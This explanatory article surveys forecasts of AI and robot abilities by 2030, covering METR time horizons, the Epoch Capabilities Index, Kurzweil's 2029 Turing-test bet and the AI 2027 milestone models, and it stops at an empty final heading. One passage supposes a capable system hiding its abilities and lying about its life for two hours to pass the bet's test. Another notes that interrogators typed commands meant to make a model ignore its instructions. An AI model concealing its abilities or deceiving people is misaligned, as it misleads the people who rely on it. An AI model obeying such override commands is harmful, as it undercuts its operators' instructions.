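# Forecasts of what AI and robots will be able to do by 2030

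## What a forecast about 2030 has to specify

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030 are dated predictions about what computers and robots will be able to do, how widely people will use them and how the economy will change as a result. Inventors, AI companies, research institutes, survey panels, banks and government departments publish these forecasts, which differ widely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects no robot that can get around almost any American home to be on sale before 2030, even at a high price.

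Two forecasts can seem to contradict each other and both come true if one is about software and the other is about robots. For example, one forecast might say that by 2030 an AI system will do any job that a remote worker does through a computer, and another that in 2030 no robot will be able to clean, tidy and do the laundry in whatever home it enters. Both could be right, because remote work requires only software that can read, write and operate other software, while housework requires hands, balance and the ability to cope with an unfamiliar home.

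### Event, criterion, date and condition

To be checkable later, a forecast needs to name an event, give a date or a probability for it, and state a success criterion, which is the condition that decides whether the event happened. "AI will be as good as a doctor by 2030" has no success criterion, so one reader might count a system that passes the medical licensing exam, while another might wait until a hospital lets it treat patients without supervision.

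Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a forecast in January 2026 that has all the parts. Her event was progress in software engineering. Her criterion was the longest "time horizon" METR would have measured by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The record was then about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised that to 24 because recent progress might have been faster. This was her median forecast, meaning she thought a higher and a lower result equally likely. She gave roughly a one in five chance to a result below about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and the same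 chance to a result above about 40 hours (her 80th).

Within weeks a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reached an estimated 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative. In May METR added a notice to its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Her median was above that limit, so the chart could not confirm it. Forecasters who tie a criterion to one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) risk being unable to check their forecasts because the benchmark cannot reliably measure more capable models.

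When a forecast is a date, its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened. For a group, the median is the middle answer. A forecaster whose median is 2032 can still give a sizeable chance that the event will happen by 2028. Some forecasts are conditional and apply only if a stated assumption holds, such as no government slowdown. If survey respondents estimate when AI will match people, assuming that it does so before 2100, their median is earlier because it excludes the probability they give to "later" or "never". A scenario is a description of a possible future that planners use to test their decisions. It has no probability attached unless its writers state one.

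### Capability, deployment and economic effect

A forecast can concern any of three stages: capability (a system can do the task), deployment (the system is in wide use), or economic effect (the system has changed output or employment).

A forecast about driverless taxis has to specify whether it means capability, deployment or economic effect. A car that carries a passenger across a city with nobody at the wheel demonstrates the capability, even if engineers chose the route and the weather. Deployment means that a company sells rides every day, in many cities, with few enough human interventions that the service makes money. The intervention rate, how often a person has to step in to help the car, matters a great deal because a fleet that needs one remote helper per vehicle saves very little by removing the driver. Economic effects would come later still, sometimes many years after the first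 ride, and would show up in fares, in the number of people who earn a living by driving, or in where people choose to live. A person who wrote in 2010 that cars would drive themselves by 2020 could claim success or concede failure, depending on which stage they meant.

People who bet money on a forecast have to settle its terms beforehand. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) recalls a 2010 bet with his friend Ryan Avent about the future of autonomous vehicles. The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won.

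### AGI, the singularity and the intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. This definition is ambiguous. "People" may mean the average adult or the best specialist, "most" may mean 60% or 99%, and some definitions include physical work while others cover only work done on a computer. Two forecasters whose AGI dates are ten years apart may therefore expect the same machines over that decade and disagree only about which of them count as AGI. People also tend to raise the standard once a system meets it. Chess and speech recognition both counted as marks of intelligence until computers could do them, after which many people called them mere computation. Putting the criterion in writing helps prevent this.

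The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence transforms human life faster than people can foresee. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates rapidly as a result. Some evidence on whether AI is already speeding up that research appeared in November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had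 found most useful. Faster growth in spending and other inputs may be a rival explanation. It appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that the technology writer Ramez Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A single doubling of speed also falls well short of an explosion, which requires each round of improvement to speed up the next.

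### Why one model has two time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and many of the shorter forecasts use it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

METR pays skilled programmers and security specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives each AI model six tries at every task. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a smooth curve to that decline. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

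For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed on the forum LessWrong. Suppose that the model gets ten tasks of each length. It should finish about eight of the 25-minute tasks and about five of the 137-minute ones. The model is the same in both cases; only the demand for reliability has changed, and the horizon shrinks by a factor of more than five. A curve of the kind that METR uses has the form

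p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. The two GPT-5 figures give k ≈ 0.8. The same curve then yields about 66% success at one hour, 39% at four hours and 27% at eight. So a model with a two-hour horizon will complete some full-day tasks and also botch some half-hour ones.

A horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not the time that an AI system can work unattended, though readers often assume the latter. The systems usually finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the human times come from people new to the project, comparable to a freelance contractor in the first hours of a job. An employee who knows the code would need less time. The paper also cautions that the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each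 with a clear goal that a program can score. An eight-hour horizon on such tasks therefore does not show that AI can do every job for a working day.

### General AI systems in late 2026

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements put the doubling time closer to four months. The 50% horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, but the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because there are too few hard tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks, and only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Small choices in the analysis now affect the results too. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake in March, recent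 models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the chart before the ceiling, had a horizon of about four hours at 80% success.

One outside check suggests that the slope of METR's time horizon trend deserves more trust than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added the uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those completion times as large as the spread between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In a second outside check, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from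 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who extends the line to 2030 assumes that each future doubling will take about as much effort as the last, and Fithian's result gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

On 20 November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

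The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they score near 100%, so Epoch AI combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put it in the high 160s at the end of 2026. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's figure. Some analysts now use the index to estimate horizons that METR cannot measure.

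Both measures concern capability on tidy tasks, and results from real work are lower. OpenAI reported that by October its agents (AI systems that carry out a task in many steps) completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam, after adjusting for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons he infers from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. His adjustments are debatable, and OpenAI's success rates are climbing fast, but the gap is too large for these to explain. Epoch AI also gave six models tasks from its own office. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real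 work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its index. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released only on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

### Why physical skill has lagged

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that matching a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is called Moravec's paradox, and events since have mostly supported it. In late November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This is a second-hand report of a very large claim, but nobody has made a comparable claim about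 robots doing housework.

The usual explanation is that walking and grasping feel effortless because natural selection worked on them for millions of years, while algebra feels hard because it is recent. A related difficulty is that people cannot put such skills into words. Hardly anyone who can pick a wet glass out of a sink could write down the rules for how tightly to grip it.

Neither point proves that robots must stay behind. Modern systems learn from examples, which is how machines learned to recognise faces, so engineers no longer need to write the rules down. But robots lack examples. The internet holds an enormous supply of text and code, but no comparable record of what fingers feel. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, has driven recent gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically and at once. A robot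 practises in real time, breaks things, and often needs a person to judge whether a bed is properly made. If simulation or large collections of recorded movement remove those obstacles, the lag could shrink quickly, though the paradox gives no basis for predicting when.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared fields including self-driving and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. A forecaster extending the software trend to robots therefore needs separate evidence for where robots start and how fast they improve.

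### The forecasters and their dates

| Forecaster | Predicted event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Human-level AI; the singularity | 2029; 2045 |
| AI Futures Project | An automated coder, able to take over the coding work of an AI company | Before or about 2030 |
| AI laboratories | AI that carries out AI research | Before 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Present trends in computing power and benchmark scores continue | To 2030 |
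| Expert panels and surveys | AGI, on each survey's own definition | Medians near the middle of the century |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | AI that passes a fixed list of tests | A median that moves as forecasters revise |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | AI still fails several of ten listed tasks | End of 2027 |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | A robot on sale that can get around almost any US home | No earlier than 2030 |
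| Humanoid robot makers and banks | Mass production and sale of humanoid robots | Company targets before 2030; bank forecasts to 2035 and 2050 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists | Large economic effects, at the pace of earlier technologies | Over decades |
| OECD and UK government | Several possible futures, with no single predicted event | 2030 |

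## Ray Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029

Ray Kurzweil, who has worked on AI for more than sixty years, forecasts AGI by 2029. In an email printed in Marcus (2024), *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, he defined AGI as AI that can perform "any cognitive task an educated human can". He forecasts that the singularity, in which people merge with AI and add vast computing power to their biological brains, will come in 2045. In an interview with The New York Times, summarised in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, he said nobody can foresee the result because people cannot anticipate what a machine thousands or millions of times more powerful than a brain would do.

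The 2029 forecast is about capability, so a single system that could do the tasks would confirm it. It covers only "cognitive" tasks, not physical work, so a lack of household robots in 2029 would not count against Kurzweil. The 2045 forecast is about a change in human life, and it is hard to say what observation in 2045 would refute it.

### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil derived the later date in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, mostly from the falling price of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

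1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, up from a little over $10¹¹ when he wrote.
3. That is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each, so every year will add at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶, or roughly 10¹⁶ per person. Each year's new hardware will therefore match the whole of humanity.
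5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations per second. A year's spending will then buy 10³⁵, a billion times the human total.
6. A billionfold excess is enough to transform human life, so the singularity falls in about 2045.

Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on its last step. He does not expect a singularity in the early 2030s, because matching humanity's computing power would not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why a billionfold excess would be transformative and a smaller one would not. If he had chosen a thousandfold excess, the same arithmetic would have given a date in the late 2030s.

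The forecast date depends far less on the estimate for the human brain than on how fast computing power per dollar grows. Between steps 1 and 5, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows a billionfold in about 13 to 15 years, doubling every five or six months. At that speed, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate would move the date by only about three years. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead, the thirty doublings would take sixty years and the singularity would be delayed to the 2090s.

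Kurzweil accepts that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and he expected the software to come from neuroscience. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of scanning data were both doubling every year, so he thought researchers would learn how the brain works in time to copy its methods by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never converted this progress into years or compared it with the progress in hardware. The large language models that now come closest to his goal learned from text, without a map of the brain to copy. Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, but mostly for reasons other than the ones he originally gave.

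### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, each presented as human. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify the person. Turing left open who should judge and who should compete. Kurzweil (2002) set out rules for both in *A wager on the Turing test*.

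A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, are two of the members and together choose a neutral third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine and must be strangers to the judges. Each judge interviews the machine and each foil by text message for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Neither the machine nor the foils have to tell the truth, so the machine may invent a childhood and a job.

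After the interviews, the computer must pass two tests. In one, each judge decides whether each candidate is human or a machine, and at least two of the three judges must decide that the computer is human. In the other, each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils.

An invented set of rankings shows how the two can give different results:

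| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (human) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben (human) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Dee (human) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that each judge decides that the lowest-ranked candidate is the machine. Judges 1 and 2 choose Dee, and only Judge 3 identifies the computer. The computer has fooled two of the three judges, so it passes the verdict test. However, its median rank of 2 beats only Dee's, so it fails the ranking test and Kurzweil does not win. If Judges 1 and 2 had each placed the computer one rank higher, its median would have been 3, level with Ben's, and it would have passed both tests. The computer could also rank above two people but fail the verdict test, because a suspicious judge may call several candidates machines.

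The ranking test is demanding even for a perfect imitator. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, every order of the four candidates would be equally likely. The computer would then fool at least two judges about 84% of the time but pass the ranking test only about 56% of the time. Each session includes at least three such trials, and the published rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. A perfect imitator would succeed in about 59% of sessions if the committee required two passes out of three, and in about 18% if it required all three. Kurzweil can improve his chances by calling earlier sessions if he raises the money, but the foundation does not have to hold more than two before the final one in 2029.

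### Recent Turing test experiments

Until a few years ago, no machine came close to passing the Turing test. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Language models then improved quickly. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games against a model.

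That game gave players one partner at a time, so they could not compare a person with a machine directly. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's harder version. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Across 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s included as a check, 23% of the time. If they had been guessing, they would have chosen ELIZA about 50% of the time.

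Jones and Bergen told the two successful models to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and does not know much about the world. With only a brief instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and Llama 38%. Results also depended on the interrogators. With the persona, Llama won 65% of its games against Prolific participants but only 45% against the students, who may have had more in common with the human players, such as campus slang and places to eat. GPT-4.5 still won 69% of its games against students.

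Later experiments have varied the setting more than the difficulty. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish, in a May 2026 study that 36 people completed. Judges had to put written questions to a person and a model at least three times before making a final decision. Speech seems harder to imitate. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 84% of recorded dialogues between a person and a machine. The bet uses only text, so a synthetic voice would not give the computer away.

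None of these experiments comes near the conditions of the bet:

| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five minutes for two simultaneous chats | Two hours with each candidate |
| Candidates | One person, one machine | Three people, one machine |
| Judges | Students and paid volunteers | Three people chosen by the committee |
| To pass | Interrogators cannot reliably pick the person | Fool two of three judges and match two foils' median ranks |

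Time is probably the largest difference. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages, few enough for a machine to get by on short, casual answers. Over two hours a judge can ask for a long story, return to its details an hour later and set tasks that most people would find tedious or difficult. According to *Who are you?*, Turing gave the figure of five minutes in a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as part of the test, though it is sometimes taken to be his standard. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers to make the test more exacting.

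### Why passing and general ability can come apart

A very capable system might fail the bet's test because it seems too capable. In Jones and Bergen's study, judgments that a witness was human because it did not know something were among the most accurate. A system that can prove theorems and write in fifty languages would have to hide these abilities for two hours, make plausible mistakes and keep lying about its life. AI companies have little reason to build such a system, since they train their products to be honest about what they are. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* concludes that Kurzweil should therefore lose under a strict reading of the rules, although Kapor might concede if he came to believe that AI was intelligent enough. Kurzweil's side could also adapt an existing model for the test. The persona instructions show how much this can help, but nobody has shown that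 such a persona would remain convincing for two hours.

A pass, however, might not show AGI. Interrogators in the five-minute games mostly made small talk, and only 12% tested knowledge and reasoning. They relied heavily on whether a witness's language and manner seemed human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is and gives only indirect evidence of intelligence. Two hours of hard questioning would test far more, including memory and reasoning, but a conversation cannot show that a system can complete a month's work, notice its own errors and recover from them. AI systems still struggle with such work, as Epoch AI found with its office tasks.

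Kapor disagreed with Kurzweil, arguing that people learn through their bodies, emotions and dealings with one another, and that much of this experience is never written down. He thought a careful judge would eventually detect a machine that imitated people using only what it had read. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil replied that brain research was accelerating and would let programmers build machines that think as people do.

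The evidence so far counts against Kapor, at least in short conversations. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to spot the machine in Jones and Bergen's study. Interrogators did better when they said something bizarre or typed commands designed to make a language model ignore its instructions. The models had learned from a vast number of people's descriptions of heat, hunger and embarrassment, and this second-hand knowledge was enough for a five-minute conversation. Kapor's argument is strongest for the long interviews that he and Kurzweil agreed on, which researchers have not yet tried.

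### The odds on the bet

Forecasters disagree widely about who will win. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put Kurzweil's chance at 85% on 9 November 2025, based on 525 forecasters. On Manifold, a site where people trade on predictions with play money, 985 traders put it at 54% on 10 June 2026. These are the latest figures available for each site. The gap already existed in November 2025, when Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* listed the same market at 52%.

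The two groups may disagree less about AI than about how the bet will be run. A related Manifold market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, stood at 60% in July 2025 and depends on the Long Now Foundation's own test. Somebody has to convene the committee, find judges and prepare a suitable machine before the end of 2029, and a trader who doubts any of this will happen has reason to bet on Kapor however fast AI improves. Neither price is a probability of AGI. Metaculus has a separate question about a general AI system, and its median in late October 2026 was November 2030, after the bet's deadline.

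### Kurzweil's record and the dispute over his definition

Kurzweil told Science Friday that in 1999 he predicted AI would pass the Turing test and reach AGI by 2029. Few forecasters in this field have kept the same date for so long. Machines were nowhere near either goal in 1999. Results since 2023 have made the Turing test prediction look much more plausible, but it remains open whether AI will reach AGI by 2029.

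His 1999 writing is sometimes credited with a bolder forecast that machines would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. That forecast failed. No program had won the Loebner grand prize by then, and Jones and Bergen describe their 2025 result as the first pass of the standard three-party test. Being six years off over a quarter of a century would be respectable for a short test with lay interrogators, but no system has yet passed the long test that Kurzweil chose.

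In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil talked to the program, published the transcript and rejected the claim. He also predicted a long period of dubious claims before a program really passed, and that prediction has held up well.

Kurzweil told Wired in June 2024 that AI's poetry was "not up to the best human poets", that he was unsure it would be by 2029, and that it might take until 2032 (quoted in Mind Matters, 2024). In *The Great AI Retrenchment has begun*, Marcus accused him of delaying his AGI forecast by three years and changing its standard from general intelligence to excellent poetry. Kurzweil replied by email that he had neither revised nor redefined his forecast. He said that matching the best poets was a higher bar than AGI and could take longer. Marcus withdrew the claim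 about the date but stood by his own prediction that AGI will not arrive by 2029.

The reply settles the date but not what counts as AGI. On Science Friday, Kurzweil described AGI as a computer that can do basically "anything a human can do". If that means anything that any human can do, AGI needs expertise in every field, which no single person has, and must write as well as the best poets. That standard is far stricter than the bet. If poetry of that quality is beyond AGI, "any cognitive task an educated human can" has to mean what a typical educated person can do. A system could meet that lower standard in 2029 and still fall short of the best specialists in many fields. Kurzweil could then claim success while Marcus, with a stricter list of tasks, denied it.

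## The AI Futures Project and the AI laboratories: automated AI research before 2030

Kurzweil arrived at his forecast of 2029 by comparing computers with brains. A newer argument for dates before 2030 starts from the fact that AI systems already write much of the code at the companies that build them. If they also took over the rest of the research, each generation could help build a better one.

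The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) turns this argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In the story, AI takes over OpenBrain's coding in early 2027, then its research, and surpasses people at every intellectual task by the end of the year.

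The authors did not think this timetable more likely than not. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that their median dates were later than the year in the title. One of the authors replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year in each of their forecasts. Both can be true, because a forecaster can give 2027 a higher probability than any other year and still put more than half of the total probability on later years. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timetable was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

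### From coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define four milestones:

| Milestone | Criterion | Date in the scenario | Speed of software research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, in 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, on 5% of its computing power | March 2027 | 5 |
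| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and numbers | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at the company | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is ahead of the best professionals by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

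A speed of 5 means that one week of research with AI improves the company's algorithms as much as five weeks without it. The figure excludes progress from buying more chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland date each step by guessing how long people alone would need, with a fixed supply of chips, and dividing by the speed-up from AI. They think people would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. That work would take about nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. Their simulation, in which the pace rises from 25 to 250 times during the step, gives a median of about four months.

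The 19 years is a guess, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. The range for the last step is 2.4 years to 1 million years. So even if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% range for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If coding filled half of a research cycle, doing it instantly would only double the pace of research. They get from two to five by counting other gains, such as moving computing power more flexibly between projects.

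Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on what Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) call research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. New ideas become harder to find as a field advances. If AI systems' research taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. If not, progress slows until more chips arrive. Their simulations in *AI Futures Model* produced both outcomes. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

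### Dating the automated coder from time horizons

Since December 2025 the group has forecast a somewhat easier first milestone, the automated coder. An AI system meets this milestone when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because this concerns only one company, it could happen before other businesses had changed much. Outsiders would find it hard to check, because no company has to make that choice.

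The oldest way to forecast the date of the milestone is to extrapolate METR's time horizons. The forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and the horizon that an automated coder would require. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours. If an automated coder requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow 500-fold, which takes about nine doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take three years, putting the milestone in April 2029.

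The table repeats the calculation for other assumptions, with a constant doubling time:

| Required 80% horizon, in working time | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | April 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 1 year | April 2029 | May 2030 |
| 3 years | October 2029 | February 2031 |
| 10 years | May 2030 | November 2031 |

All of these requirements are the forecasters' own estimates, and nobody has measured the right figure. In *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), Nikola Jurkovic's median requirement was 1.5 months and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

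A second assumption can make the requirement almost irrelevant. Lifland gave a 45% chance that doublings would get easier, and modelled this by making each one take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the series is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings therefore fits into 45 months. If those months start in March 2025, the horizon would pass any requirement, including 1,200 years, by December 2028. The forecasters expect some such curve because they think AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which means the horizon must at some point become infinite. That does not establish that the curve has started to bend, or that 10% is the right rate.

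The original calculation also contained a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In the authors' example, research halfway there should have run at 1.87 times the human pace, but the code calculated 3.06. Correcting this moved the median of one of their two models by about nine months.

### Dating it from coding uplift and revenue

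In August 2026 the group changed its preferred method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift that an automated coder would give and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

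*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, it would reach 19 in May 2028.

The date depends on today's uplift, which is uncertain. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The date moves to about May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2, and to April 2030 with 1.04. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of ten months, the date is February 2030. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

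The evidence for the doubling time is weak. It comes mostly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated that AI sped up their work by a factor of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen it to about 3.5 months because the newer model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five out of deference to colleagues. He concedes that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but argues that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias had grown. It may have grown, and the two figures come from different surveys. The first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all. In METR's randomised trial of open-source developers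 using early-2025 tools, tasks took longer with AI than without it.

The third method uses revenue. So far the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship to guess how much revenue the company would have when it achieved an automated coder. If that were twenty times its present revenue, the company would get there in about 16 months with tenfold growth a year, or about 22 months with fivefold growth. They expect growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Accountants can check revenue, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

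All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo says this makes him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They say they tried not to look at the results first but may have been biased without noticing. Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift figures.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from outside the group, uses fewer assumptions and gives a later date. It leaves out the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and it does not treat research taste as a separate skill. Its milestone, 99% automation of AI research and development, covers more than coding, which explains some of the gap between 2028 and 2032.

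### How the dates have moved

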